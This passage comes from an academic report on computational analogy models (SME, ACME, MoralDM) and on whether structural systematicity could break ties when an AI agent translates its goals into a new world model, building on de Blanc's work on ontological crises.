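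A supporter of systematicity need not measure a structure's worth by the number of bits. The preference for connected relations is supposed to reflect what a mapping lets someone infer, and a fact that follows from others takes few bits to state precisely because someone can infer it. A causal rule may be short and still make many predictions that later observations could test. But that is a reason to value the general rule about differences and flow, which both maps preserve. Only Map A gets the structural credit, because the example includes the cause as a fact about two particular tanks.

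### The dispute over hand-coded descriptions

If the wording of the models can decide which map wins, whoever writes the models has a great deal of influence. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) made this a central criticism of SME and of much other work in artificial intelligence. They argue that programs that start from hand-coded descriptions, such as SME and BACON (a model of scientific discovery), leave out what they call high-level perception, the process of making sense of complex data in terms of concepts. When someone describes the solar system to SME as a few statements about mass, attraction and revolution, the description already contains most of the insight behind the analogy.

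Chalmers and colleagues think that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thought, even in principle, so they reject the defence that another program could eventually supply the descriptions. The right description of a thing depends on the context, which in an analogy includes what the thing is compared with. They prefer programs such as Copycat, which describes and matches at the same time.

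In their reply, *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998) accept that perception and matching affect each other but deny that this makes them inseparable. The heart and lungs also depend on each other, yet biologists have learned a great deal by studying the circulatory and respiratory systems separately. They suggest that the mind alternates between building descriptions and comparing them. One of their examples is an experiment by Medin and colleagues (1993), in which people saw a figure that could be seen as having three or four prongs. Those who compared it with a three-pronged figure said both had three prongs, while those who compared it with a four-pronged figure said both had four. On their account, people first see only bumps in the outline. The comparison then suggests how many of the bumps are prongs, and people look again.

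They also cite PHINEAS, the program that learned about heat from water flow, as evidence that this can work, since it alternated between comparing descriptions and extending them. They count 88 relations between 11 objects in its descriptions for one example, compared with 15 relations between 9 objects in one of Copycat's problems. They say that SME's inputs usually include irrelevant facts and misleading matches, and that some of these inputs were generated by other programs for other purposes.

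Forbus and colleagues' most effective argument is that Copycat can match two different concepts, such as "successor" and "predecessor", only if its designers have linked them in advance. The designers also set by hand how readily each match can occur. Forbus and colleagues ask what Copycat could do with this problem: if abc becomes abd, does "Mercury, Venus, Earth" become "Mercury, Venus, Mars" or "Mercury, Venus, Jupiter"? Copycat would need an existing link between the order of the alphabet and distance from the sun, whereas SME could match the two orders without one, given only a description of each.

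SME can do this, however, only if the two descriptions use the same relation. In an example from Forbus and colleagues, SME cannot align LOUDER(Fred, Gina) with BIGGER(Bruno, Peewee), because the relations are different. It can align GREATER[LOUDNESS(Fred), LOUDNESS(Gina)] with GREATER[SIZE(Bruno), SIZE(Peewee)], because the relations are identical and SME lets different functions match. Forbus and colleagues accept that the results of a comparison depend crucially on the descriptions.

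The reply rebuts the claim that matching cannot be studied separately. It does not show which of two equally accurate descriptions a program should use, and that question must be answered before systematicity can serve as a tie-breaker. A larger description makes it harder for a researcher to arrange the result, but a single AND was enough to change the winner in the two-tank example.

Later work has reduced the role of hand-coding. According to Gentner and Forbus, people wrote most of SME's inputs in the early years, but other systems have produced most of them for the past two decades. One of these systems, CogSketch, works out relations such as "above", "touching" and "inside" from drawings. The same kinds of description are used for geometric analogies, odd-one-out problems and Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used test of reasoning about patterns. The model scores in the 61st percentile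 on Raven's. A description that has to work for several tasks is hard to tailor to one answer. However, designers still decide which relations CogSketch can detect, and good scores on tests with known answers do not show that the same set of relations would lead to the right translation of a goal.

### Possible remedies

One remedy is to decide in advance which relations count as higher-order. If AND does not count, Map B's score returns to 0.27. But Falkenhainer and colleagues name IMPLIES alongside CAUSE as a typical higher-order relation, and IMPLIES can inflate the score just as AND did. In standard logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X and Y are both true. The old model could therefore include IMPLIES[LARGER(u,v), LEFT-OF(u,v)], and the new model the corresponding statement about q and p, which would again give Map B a score of 1.00. The list could exclude IMPLIES too, or admit it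 only for genuine laws. Gentner and Forbus name causal, mathematical and spatial relations as the kinds that constrain other relations. A list that covers all three allows more empty structure, but a shorter one excludes analogies that the theory was meant to include.

Requiring causal content is stricter and excludes both AND and IMPLIES in this example, because a tank's size does not cause its position. But the requirement does not specify how to write the causes. If each model contains only the general rule that differences cause flow, both maps preserve the rule equally well. Map A then preserves only GREATER and FLOW as facts about particular objects, which score 0.18, while Map B's three isolated relations still score 0.27. So Map A's advantage depends on writing the cause as a fact about tanks u and v. This is a natural way to describe a single situation, but a model that has to make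 predictions for every state would more naturally contain the general rule.

A third possibility is to learn the code from data. Cornuéjols recommends giving short descriptions to common or important concepts, so that code lengths reflect expectations about the world. He suggests that practice with analogies could improve these expectations. In a code based on frequency, CAUSE would get a 3-bit name if it made up one in eight statements in a large collection of models, and a 2-bit name if it made up one in four.

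Learning removes some of the arbitrariness, but it can reduce the weight given to causal structure. The more often CAUSE appears in the collection, the shorter its name becomes and the smaller the penalty for a map that fails to preserve it. An agent that had learned mostly from descriptions of machines would therefore penalize the loss of a causal relation less than one that had learned mostly from floor plans. Frequency measures how surprising a relation is, not how much it matters to the goal. The result would also depend on who chose the collection.

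Learning could help the structural score by making descriptions more uniform. Forbus and colleagues describe experiments by Kotovsky and Gentner (1990) in which four-year-olds had to match a pattern such as black-grey-black with either big-little-big or big-big-little. At first they chose at random. They could see the match after intensive practice with patterns of one kind, or after learning words for patterns such as symmetry. Forbus and colleagues suggest that children start with idiosyncratic descriptions and gradually adopt a standard set of dimensions, which makes different subjects easier to compare. A standard vocabulary would prevent an accidental mismatch between GREATER and LESS, but it would not determine whether to join LARGER and LEFT-OF with AND, or whether to write a cause as a particular fact or a general rule.

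An agent could also test how much the result depends on wording. It could score both maps under many equivalent versions of the two models and accept a map only if it came first in every version. Forbus and Gentner did something similar when they ran SME on versions of the same stories with more or less surface detail and checked whether the ranking changed. In the two-tank example, the agent would accept neither map, because adding a single AND to the original wording changes the winner from Map A to Map B.

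## How goals and evaluations enter human analogies

People who face an ambiguous analogy can usually consider what they want to use it for, as well as its structure and description length. They may also carry over judgements along with facts. For example, someone who compares a politician to Hitler is judging the politician as well as describing them.

### Holyoak's pragmatic account

In 1985, Keith Holyoak defined analogy as "similarity with respect to a goal". As Gentner explains, Holyoak was interested in how people use analogies to solve problems, and proposed that their goals guide the matching. If so, two people with different goals could match the same two domains differently. Gentner replied in 1989 that goals influence an analogy before and after the matching, but not during it. A goal can first affect which earlier case people remember and which facts about it they consider, and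 later which inferences they use.

Gentner also objected that structure played no part in Holyoak's account. Spellman and Holyoak (1996), in *Pragmatics in Analogical Mapping*, call this a misunderstanding, because Holyoak had described mapping as a search for an approximate structural match. They defend a later version, the multiconstraint theory, which ACME implements. On this theory, people prefer mappings that serve their purpose, that are one-to-one and structurally consistent, and that match relations with similar meanings. These preferences are not strict, so a strong one can outweigh the others.

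A goal can also be part of what someone is comparing. Hitler wanted to take over more countries, and perhaps Saddam Hussein did too. A match between those aims is an ordinary match between relations. The pragmatic account instead concerns the purpose of the person making the comparison, such as the Bush administration's wish in 1991 to win support for military action against Iraq.

### When structure leaves a mapping open

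Spellman and Holyoak tested the account with stories about an explorer who reports to a federation on two new planets. One planet has a large, prosperous country called Anthar, whose president is compassionate. The other has two countries. Grandus is large and rich, but its emperor is evil. Minutus is small and poor, but its king is kind. Anthar therefore resembles Grandus in wealth and Minutus in values. Some students judged whether each country would make a good trading partner, which depended on its goods. Others judged whether it should join the federation, which depended on its openness and respect for life. A third group judged both. All the students then wrote down which country or countries on the other planet matched Anthar.

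| Students' task | Chose Grandus | Chose Minutus | ACME: Grandus | ACME: Minutus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 54% | 19% | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Membership | 21% | 58% | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Both | 50% | 35% | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The percentages come from 104 students, and the rest of each group gave another answer or none. The two right-hand columns show how strongly ACME supported each match. ACME gives every possible pairing an activation a, which changes in each round t according to

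a(t+1) = a(t)(1 − d) + E[1 − a(t)] + I[a(t) + 0.3].

E is the total support from compatible pairings, I is the total opposition from competing ones (a negative number), and d is a small decay rate. Activations stay between −0.3 and 1, and the program runs until they settle. To represent a purpose, Spellman and Holyoak added a little opposition to pairings of things unrelated to that purpose. This was enough to reverse ACME's preference, although the descriptions of the countries stayed the same.

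In another experiment, with 159 students, a country called Barebrute gives military aid and receives economic aid. On the other planet, one country gives military aid and another receives economic aid, so Barebrute shares a role with each. Students making military recommendations preferred to match Barebrute with the country that gives military aid, by 65 per cent to 29. Those making economic recommendations preferred the country that receives economic aid, but only by 43 per cent to 35.

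Gentner's theory can explain these results if people discard the facts that are irrelevant to their goal before matching. Spellman and Holyoak therefore designed a third experiment in which irrelevant facts could still make a difference. They asked 128 students to imagine that they wrote a soap opera and were suing the writers of a rival show for copying it. In the students' show, Peter is Mary's boss, is in love with her, and cheats his brother out of an inheritance. In the rival show, Nancy is John's boss and David is Lisa's, and each assistant is in love with the boss. In one version, Nancy and Lisa cheat their relatives. Peter matches Nancy or David as a boss, and John or Lisa as someone in love. The cheating favours Nancy among the bosses and Lisa among the assistants.

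The students read both plots before learning whether they had to predict an episode about work or one about romance, and then they matched the characters. Of the 88 students whose answers the researchers analysed, 72 per cent matched Peter and Mary by the relation their task had emphasised. But 65 per cent also used the cheating to match characters, though it had nothing to do with the task. If the students had discarded everything except the work relations, they would have had no reason to prefer Nancy to David. Spellman and Holyoak conclude that a goal reduces the influence of other facts but does not eliminate it. When the students wrote the predicted episode, which required more attention to the task, the cheating had no reliable effect on their choice of characters.

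The debate about when goals take effect is still open. Spellman and Holyoak acknowledge that students in the first two experiments may have thought more about the relevant facts while reading, which would have given those facts more structure to match. Students may also have found both mappings and reported the one that suited the task. The third experiment makes such explanations harder to defend, but Spellman and Holyoak accept that someone could still construct one. Forbus and Oblinger had already given goals a role in a version of SME in 1990.

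When structure did not settle the match, people's purposes shifted it, and this result matters more than the timing for choosing between two maps. But these students could already judge the countries on both planets by the standard their task supplied, whereas an agent that has not yet translated its utility function has no such standard for the new model.

### The Gulf War and the Second World War

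People given the same task can also resolve an ambiguity in different ways. In *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, Spellman and Holyoak (1992) asked 122 students to suppose that Saddam Hussein corresponded to Hitler, and then to find Second World War counterparts for George Bush, the United States, Iraq, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. They ran the study on 17 and 18 January 1991, just after the Gulf War began.

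Bush could correspond to Churchill, who led the early opposition to Hitler, or to Roosevelt, who was president of the same country. The United States could correspond to Britain or to the United States during World War II. The table covers the 42 students who knew enough about the war and gave one of these answers.

| | United States matched with wartime United States | United States matched with Britain |
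|---|---|---|
| Bush matched with Roosevelt | 21 | 2 |
| Bush matched with Churchill | 6 | 13 |

In 34 of the 42 cases, students matched the leader and the country as a pair. The choice also affected other matches. When students had matched the United States with its wartime self, half of those who found a partner for Saudi Arabia chose Britain. When they had matched the United States with Britain, none chose Britain for Saudi Arabia, and most chose France. Spellman and Holyoak compare the two patterns to a drawing of a cube that people can see in two ways, but not in a mixture of both.

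A month later, they gave 76 other students one of four short histories of the war, all accurate but with different emphases. Among students who read the history emphasising Roosevelt and the United States, 11 matched Bush and his country with that pair and one chose Churchill and Britain. Among those who read the history emphasising Churchill and Britain, 11 chose that pair and two chose the other. The other two histories emphasised the leader of one country and the actions of the other, but most students still matched Bush and his country with a leader and that leader's own country. Across all four histories, 44 of the 50 students in the main analysis did so. Changing which true facts a history included was therefore enough to change which consistent mapping people preferred.

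Students preferred consistent matches but did not always make them. In a science-fiction version, where a good king ruled the poor country and an evil dictator ruled the rich one, 9 of 22 students matched a good president with the king but matched the president's rich country with the dictator's.

The students disagreed about whether Bush corresponded to Churchill or Roosevelt, but both men led countries that had resisted Hitler. Someone who admired both would probably judge the Gulf War the same way under either mapping. An ambiguous mapping changes the evaluation only when the possible counterparts differ in value, as the hot and cold bodies do in the two-tank example.

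The choice of base had a larger effect on the verdict. Supporters of the Gulf War compared Saddam Hussein with Hitler, while opponents compared the war with Vietnam. Spellman and Holyoak argue that once people had assigned the roles of aggressor, victim and defender from the Second World War, they readily inferred that the United States was right to intervene. But Spellman and Holyoak report only which matches students made, not whether those students approved of the war. Structural consistency within either comparison could not show which earlier war was the better guide.

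### Passing a feeling from base to target

Thagard and Shelley (2001), in *Emotional analogies and analogical inference*, identify three ways in which analogies involve emotion. An analogy can be about an emotion, as when a song compares love to a rose. It can produce a new emotion, as when a joke causes amusement. It can also transfer an emotion, so that someone's feelings about the base become a guide to the target. The comparison of Saddam Hussein with Hitler transfers emotion in this way. The listener already hates and fears Hitler, accepts that Saddam has the same role, and comes to feel the same about Saddam. The translated utility function U(f(x)) transfers value in a similar way.

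Empathy is another case of transfer. Barnes and Thagard (*Empathy and Analogy*, 1997) argue that it is a kind of analogical thinking. A person who wants to understand a colleague's reaction to losing a job might remember a similar loss, match the two situations, and infer that the colleague feels what they felt then. The colleague can correct this inference because it is about a fact, namely how the colleague feels. When people use an analogy to decide how they ought to feel about a war, nobody can correct their conclusion in the same way.

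An analogy can also change how much people value something. During the Cold War, American officials compared countries that might become communist to a row of dominoes. *MoralDM* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) points out that this comparison justified great sacrifices to protect countries of little strategic importance. Those countries seemed valuable because the analogy implied that one country's fall would cause others to fall. If that claim was false, there was no longer a reason to value them so highly, however well the rest of the comparison matched.

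### MoralDM

The program MoralDM uses SME to carry a decision from a solved moral problem to a new one. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) illustrates it with a convoy taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending the convoy to a larger camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 in the first camp would die. Most participants in the original experiment would not divert it. Psychologists explain such answers by sacred values, which people refuse to trade for other benefits. Here the sacred value forbids causing a death.

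The program first adds up the consequences. Diverting the convoy has a value of 1,000 − 100 = 900, and doing nothing has a value of −900. It then decides whether the two values, A and B, are close, which they are if

|A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|).

The number k lies between 0 and 1. A sacred value raises k, which makes the program less sensitive to quantities. Dehghani and colleagues report that with k at 1, the program treats the two values in the famine case as close. The printed formula does not give this result, because 900 and −900 differ by 1,800 and the right-hand side can be at most 900, so the program must have used a somewhat different calculation.

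Two modules then propose a decision. One follows rules. If the choice involves a sacred value and the outcomes are close, it selects the option that does not violate that value, and otherwise it selects the option with the highest total. The other module works by analogy:

1. SME compares the new problem with every solved problem in memory and divides each structural score by the size of the problem.
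2. The module keeps a solved problem only if this score passes a threshold and both problems have the same relation between their outcomes, such as "close".
3. From each remaining problem, it takes SME's candidate inference about which option to choose.
4. It selects the option that most of the solved problems support. If there is a tie, the higher average similarity decides.

In one solved problem, a road-safety programme saves 50 lives a year in one area, and moving its funds would save 200 lives elsewhere but lose those 50. The stored decision is to leave the funds where they are. SME matches this with leaving the convoy alone, so the analogy module recommends not diverting the convoy. If the two modules disagree, MoralDM follows the rule-based module.

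The program's designers tested it on 16 problems from two psychology papers and counted an answer as correct if most of the original participants had given it. For each problem, the analogy module could use the other problems from the same paper.

| Source of the problems | Problems | MoralDM correct | Rules alone | Analogy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waldmann and Dieterich (2007) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
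| Ritov and Baron (1999) | 12 | 11 | 8 | 11 |

Analogy helped most where the rules lacked relevant knowledge. In a problem about Israeli settlements, for example, the rules did not identify land as a sacred value. The researchers used a language program to help translate simplified English into SME's notation, which left them less room to tailor the descriptions. They still had to write eight of the twelve Ritov and Baron problems by hand.

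Dehghani and colleagues also measured how often analogy alone led to a wrong answer. They built a memory from each possible combination of eight solved problems and tested the analogy module on the problems left out. With larger memories, the module gave more correct answers and failed to answer less often, but the share of wrong answers stayed between 18 and 25 per cent. A solved problem could pass the threshold for structural similarity and still supply a decision that most people rejected.

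### Similar cases with different verdicts

Two moral problems can match closely and still call for different answers. In one of Waldmann and Dieterich's problems, a bomb in a restaurant will kill nine guests unless someone throws it onto the patio, where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to save the nine is to throw one guest onto the bomb. Participants generally accepted throwing the bomb but not the guest. Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, explain the difference by the principle of double effect, which permits causing harm as a side effect of preventing greater harm, but not as the means of preventing it.

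Blass and Forbus tested a new version of MoralDM on eight problems that formed four such pairs. They chose these eight partly because the correct answer to their other problems was always to do nothing, so a program could score well on the others by chance. The original version had been right at most 75 per cent of the time on these eight problems.

The new version uses rules to add morally relevant facts to each problem before the comparison, including whether a death is the means of saving the others. Each solved problem contains an IMPLIES statement that links such facts to the right choice. When SME copies this statement to a new problem, the program checks whether any part of it contradicts a known fact. For example, the explanation for throwing the bomb does not fit throwing the guest, because the guest's death is the means of saving the others. The program therefore rejects the match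 and tries another solved problem. With this check, it either answered correctly or gave no answer, and it answered more problems as it stored more solved ones. Comparing new problems with generalisations built from several solved problems worked as well as comparing them with every solved problem separately.

The improvement came from recording the fact on which the verdict depends and rejecting matches that get this fact wrong, not from a stronger preference for systematic matches. Bartha's requirements would rule out the same matches. The researchers supplied the deciding fact themselves when they wrote the rules and added a justification to each solved problem. Blass and Forbus suggest that a program might later learn such facts by analogy.

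Blass and Forbus cite research suggesting that people acquire moral rules from the stories of their culture. Dehghani, Sachdeva and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Cultural Narratives in Moral Decision Making*, studied how people apply such stories to unfamiliar moral situations. People who know different stories could then reach opposite verdicts on the same problem, each by carefully aligning it with a familiar case.

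Agreement with the majority cannot show which verdict is right. Blass and Forbus describe solutions to moral dilemmas as inherently subjective because they depend on the norms of the person deciding. Someone who thinks only the number of lives saved matters would say that most participants in the famine experiment chose wrongly and that MoralDM repeated their mistake. If MoralDM's memory had contained the opposite decision about road safety, SME would have carried that decision over to the convoy with the same structural score.

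## Systematicity as a tie-breaker for translating goals

At the end of the 2011 paper on ontological crises, de Blanc suggested that researchers find out how people reinterpret their values when their view of the world changes. Research on analogy might supply part of the answer. De Blanc's own procedure searches for the translation map that brings two models' predictions as close together as possible, without drawing on analogy. Systematicity could help only where several maps do this equally well.

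### De Blanc's procedure

The procedure applies to models with a finite number of states. After each action, the model moves to a next state with some probability, and that state determines how probable each sensor reading is. The old and new models can have different states, but the agent's possible actions and sensor readings are the same in both.

De Blanc looks for two maps at once. The map f gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states, and a second map, h, does the same in the opposite direction. Only f translates the goal. The purpose of h is to make the following test possible:

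1. Start from a state of the new model and use f to translate it into old states.
2. Use the old model to predict the effect of an action.
3. Use h to translate the prediction back into new states.
4. Compare the result with the new model's own prediction.

The test covers every state and action. De Blanc then repeats it with the models' roles swapped, because good maps should let either model simulate the other. The predicted sensor readings should also agree, and they can be compared directly because both models share them.

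The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution Q is from another, P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log₂[P(i) / Q(i)], summed over all outcomes i.

It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under P. Let Tᵃ stand for a model's predictions of the next state after action a, and R for its predictions of the readings, with subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. The total to minimise is

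Σₐ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ h T₀ᵃ f) + D(R₁ ‖ R₀ f) + Σₐ D(T₀ᵃ ‖ f T₁ᵃ h) + D(R₀ ‖ R₁ h).

Here h T₀ᵃ f means translating with f, predicting with the old model, and translating back with h. Each D sums the divergences over all starting states. De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in the second and fourth terms, but the matrix dimensions don't match with it included, so the version above follows the paper's description in words.

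Three requirements motivated this choice. The labels on the states should make no difference. The map should match the two models exactly if they have the same structure, and nearly exactly if they have nearly the same structure.

De Blanc tested the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A program started from random maps and made small changes that reduced the total. It sometimes got stuck at a poor solution, so de Blanc ran it ten times and kept the best result:

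| New cell | Corresponding old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The translated utility function gives the right-hand end a value of 1 and every other cell 0, as intuition suggests. The map is less reliable in the middle. An agent that moves right from cell 3 reaches cell 4, but translating into the old model and back gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36 and cell 5 a probability of 0.50. This doesn't matter when the goal concerns an end of the corridor. But if the agent had wanted to be in the old cell 2, the new cell 3 would have received half of that cell's value.

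De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The paper leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors change, when the two models divide time differently, or when their states are continuous. It also does not return to the harder case in its introduction, an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent defines temperature by the movement of atoms, then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects.

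Two people commented on the paper after jimrandomh (2011) posted its abstract on LessWrong as *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One thought that changing ontologies raised so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was doomed, or at least highly premature. The other liked the idea of minimising differences but saw no reason to choose the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They noted that D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) can differ, and wondered whether this would make an agent behave erratically as its ontology changed.

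De Blanc's total partly addresses the worry about asymmetry, since it includes both directions and stays the same when the old and new models are swapped. When no map is perfect, a different measure might still favour a different map. But if two maps both match predictions exactly, any reasonable measure of disagreement gives both of them zero, so the choice of measure can't decide between them. De Blanc's program would then settle on one or the other depending on its random starting point.

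### The proposal

The agent could use systematicity instead of chance to break the tie. It would first find all the maps tied for the best agreement in their predictions, then translate the goal with the one that has the highest structural score. In the two-tank example, Map A scores 0.91 and Map B 0.27, so "keep u full" becomes "keep p hot".

The agent in that example needs a tie-breaker only because it has never acted on the installation. Suppose there were a switch that, in the old model, raises the level of u by one. The agent could press it and time the flow. If p is at 9 and q at 3, a longer flow than usual would mean that the switch heats p, and a shorter one that it heats q.

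Suppose the flow is longer. Map A translates the starting state as (9, 3), and the old model correctly predicts a longer flow when u rises to 10. Map B translates it as (3, 9), and the old model wrongly predicts a shorter flow when u rises to 4. Prediction matching now selects Map A without systematicity, even though the sensor still does not show the flow's direction. If the switch had heated q, prediction matching would have selected Map B, regardless of Map A's higher score. An agent that can safely run such an experiment should do so before comparing structural scores.

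No published work appears to make this proposal. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* page lists posts on the subject up to November 2025, and none of their titles mentions analogy. The proposal and the arguments below are therefore original to this report, except where a source is cited.

The nearest precedent comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions work best. Liu and Stone (2006), in *Value-Function-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning Using Structure Mapping*, used a version of SME to transfer what an agent had learned from one task to another. In their simulated football game, a team of keepers tries to keep the ball from a team of takers. For each situation and action, the agent had learned an estimate q(s, a) of the total reward to expect. The program compared diagrams of which quantities affect which others, and used the best match to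 turn the estimates for three keepers and two takers into estimates for four keepers and three takers. For the quantities the agent could observe, the program found the same correspondences that people had found by hand, although the search took more than a day. Kuhlmann and Stone did something similar for board games and similar games by matching graphs of the games' rules.

In these systems, a structural match carries values from one model to another. But Liu and Stone assume that rewards in the two tasks have related meanings, whereas an agent with a new ontology has to work out what its goal means there. Their agent also keeps receiving rewards in the new task, so it can correct a bad match. An agent that has mistranslated its goal gets no such correction, because it judges the results by the mistranslated goal. Their success also doesn't support systematicity in particular, because their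 score depends on the share of links that match at each point in the diagrams and gives no extra credit for relations between relations.

### Exact symmetries

Suppose the two tanks are equally full, and the old model contains only JOINED(u,v) and JOINED(v,u). The new model has two equally warm bodies, with JOINED(p,q) and JOINED(q,p). The goal is still to keep u full. Map A and Map B each preserve both statements and score 0.18 with the values used earlier.

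Adding more structure does not break the tie if every statement in the old model stays true when u and v are exchanged. For each statement that Map A matches, the old model then also contains a version with u and v exchanged, and Map B matches that version to the same statement in the new model. The two sets of matches have the same form at every level, so their scores are equal for any multiplier. Systematicity can break the tie in the original two-tank example because exchanging u and v there preserves only the predictions and makes statements such as GREATER(u,v) false.

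Yan, Forbus and Gentner (2003) describe a case of this kind in *A theory of rerepresentation in analogical matching*. When SME compares a car with a motorcycle, it randomly matches either the car's left wheel or its right wheel to the motorcycle's wheel, because the car's two wheels have equivalent roles.

Description length can break such a tie, but only by using the names. A code might list each model's objects in alphabetical order and use one bit for "match them in this order" and two bits for "match them in reverse". The shortest description would then select Map A. If someone swapped the names of tanks u and v, it would select Map B, giving the same physical tank a different counterpart. This violates de Blanc's requirement that labels make no difference.

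A supporter of systematicity can reply that a tie is correct, since nothing in either model favours one map. SME would normally return both maps with equal scores, so the agent would at least know it had a choice to make. The designers must also have had some way to tell which tank they meant, such as its position. If they add that fact to the old model, and the new model contains a matching fact, the symmetry disappears.

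This reply is sound, but it makes the choice very fragile. A single isolated relation, such as LEFT-OF, adds 0.09 to the score of whichever map preserves it. That should decide the choice if the designers identified the tank by that relation, but it will also decide the choice if the relation is an accident of how someone arranged the bodies. Requiring a minimum difference between the scores would stop such accidents from deciding the choice, but it would also stop the relation from deciding it when the designers did rely on it.

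### When one object becomes many

New models often replace one object with many parts. If the agent learns that the hot body is a collection of molecules, structural consistency allows tank u to match only one molecule. "Keep u full" would then become "keep this molecule moving fast", which is not a sensible translation.

Most explanatory analogies match objects one-to-one, but Gentner acknowledged in 1983 that there are exceptions. The theory also allows a collection to count as one object, which suggests a solution. If the new model contains the whole set of molecules, P, and their average energy, u can match P and the level of u can match that average.

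Yan and colleagues call this kind of change entity collecting. In the car and motorcycle example, they replace the separate wheels with "the wheels of the car" and "the wheels of the motorcycle". Statements about the individual wheels become statements about the two sets, and the sets can match one to one. They add that someone needs to know whether a set makes sense. Replacing the players in a team with the team would be a mistake if most of the description concerned the players' different roles.

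The difficulty is greater for an agent whose new model does not already specify the right sets. Even 20 molecules can be divided between two bodies in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) ways. Yan and colleagues suggest preferring changes that lead to higher structural scores, other things being equal. Using this preference as a tie-breaker is risky because an agent that can choose both the sets and the map may find an artificial grouping that scores higher than the real bodies.

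Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is a partial safeguard. Where it applies, as it does to temperature, the new model contains enough information to recover the quantity, even if no variable in the model has that name. An agent could search only sets with quantities of this kind, but that would not help with goals about anything else.

Liu and Stone solve a simpler version of the problem. Four keepers have more possible passes than three, so one-to-one matching leaves some actions in the larger game unmatched. The program assigns each of these to the old action it resembles most, as if the old game contained an extra copy of that action. This works because a pass to an additional teammate is still a pass. Copying u in the same way would not give the agent a rule for combining the molecules' energies, because a molecule is not an additional tank.

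### Goals about attributes

Gentner's original rules discard attributes, but many goals are about them. The designers might want a particular tank to stay full because it is painted red, or want a machine to make objects out of carbon.

Discarding an attribute when calculating the score does not remove it from the goal. Prediction matching has already produced complete maps between the states of the two models, and the structural score only ranks them. In the two-tank example, both maps assign a level to each temperature, so the agent can evaluate "u is full" under either one. But because the original rules discard attributes, they cannot break a tie between maps that differ only in which attributes they preserve.

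Suppose that exchanging u and v leaves every relation true, but u is red and v is not. In the new model, p is red and q is not. Under the 1983 rules, Map A and Map B tie, although a person would probably choose Map A without hesitation. Later versions of SME also match attributes. With the earlier values, RED would add 0.05 to Map A's score.

This works only if the attribute has the same name in both models. In the diamond example, the atomic model has an attribute CARBON(x), while the nuclear model represents this as a relation between a nucleus and its six protons. SME will not match a statement about one thing to a statement about several. Yan and colleagues describe how to replace statements with parts of their meaning, so that "walk" and "run" can match because both involve moving. To do the same for carbon, the agent would need a definition that connects the attribute to protons. It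 could discover the connection by noticing that nuclei with six protons behave as carbon atoms do in the atomic model, but then prediction matching would have solved the problem before there were any translations to rank by systematicity.

### Structure that has no bearing on the goal

The structural score depends only on how the two models match, so the goal doesn't affect it. Suppose the designers wanted tank u to be full because it was larger and could hold a bigger reserve. In the new model, q is the larger body, so it stores more heat than p at the same temperature if both are made of the same material. Map B preserves the reason for the goal, but Map A still scores higher, 0.91 to 0.27, because it preserves a causal system unrelated to that reason.

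One remedy is to give relations more weight if they bear on the goal. Let w be the weight of LARGER, and leave every other relation with a weight of 1. Map B then scores 0.18 + 0.09w, and it overtakes Map A when

0.18 + 0.09w > 0.91,

or when w is greater than about 8.1. The weight would have to be larger still if the causal system were deeper. A stricter method would be to reject any map that does not preserve LARGER. SME has a mechanism for such demands. Forbus and colleagues use what they call match filters, through which another program can impose constraints on a match, while the structural score itself remains independent of the task. Blass and Forbus likewise improved moral decisions by rejecting matches that got a morally decisive fact wrong.

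This remedy avoids circularity if the agent decides which relations matter by asking why u was worth filling in the old model, where its goal is already defined. "Because it holds the larger reserve" is an answer in the old model's vocabulary, so the agent can use it before choosing a map. The remedy would be circular if the agent instead asked which states of the new model would be good, since it would need a map to know what its goal means there.

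A utility function does not usually include such an answer. It might give (9, 3) a value of 9 without recording why the level of u matters. The reasons may be easier to learn than this suggests, at least for human goals. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues against the common view that human values are irreducibly complex. People value many things as means to other things, so someone who knows some of a person's values can infer others, including how the person would value outcomes that have never occurred. One can trace these links between means and ends by repeatedly asking why the person values something.

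If an agent had these reasons, it could often avoid the original problem. Instead of using "the larger tank" to decide what "keep u full" means, it could translate the goal of keeping a large reserve, which might have only one plausible meaning in the new model. But asking for reasons eventually leads to something that people value for its own sake. The agent then has no further reason to show which relations matter, and is left with the structural score it started with. Weighting by relevance is therefore not necessarily circular, but it helps most with goals that are means to other goals.

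### Averaging and asking

An agent does not have to choose one map. If Map A and Map B are equally plausible, it can average the values they give:

U'(x) = ½U(f_A(x)) + ½U(f_B(x)).

With p at 9 and q at 3, the state is worth 9 under Map A and 3 under Map B, so its average value is 6. The agent now has a reason to heat both bodies, and heating both serves the original goal whichever map is right.

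This has to be an average over two finished maps. De Blanc's f can itself give probabilities to several old states, but his procedure would not choose an even mixture of Map A and Map B. Either map alone has a total divergence of zero. The mixture's is higher because it would translate (9, 3) into (9, 3) half the time and (3, 9) the other half, which makes its predictions about p and q worse.

Averaging works badly when the maps translate the goal into opposite goals. Suppose the goal were to keep u full and v empty, so that U is the level of u minus the level of v. The translated goal is p − q under Map A and q − p under Map B. Their average is zero in every state, so the agent has no reason to act.

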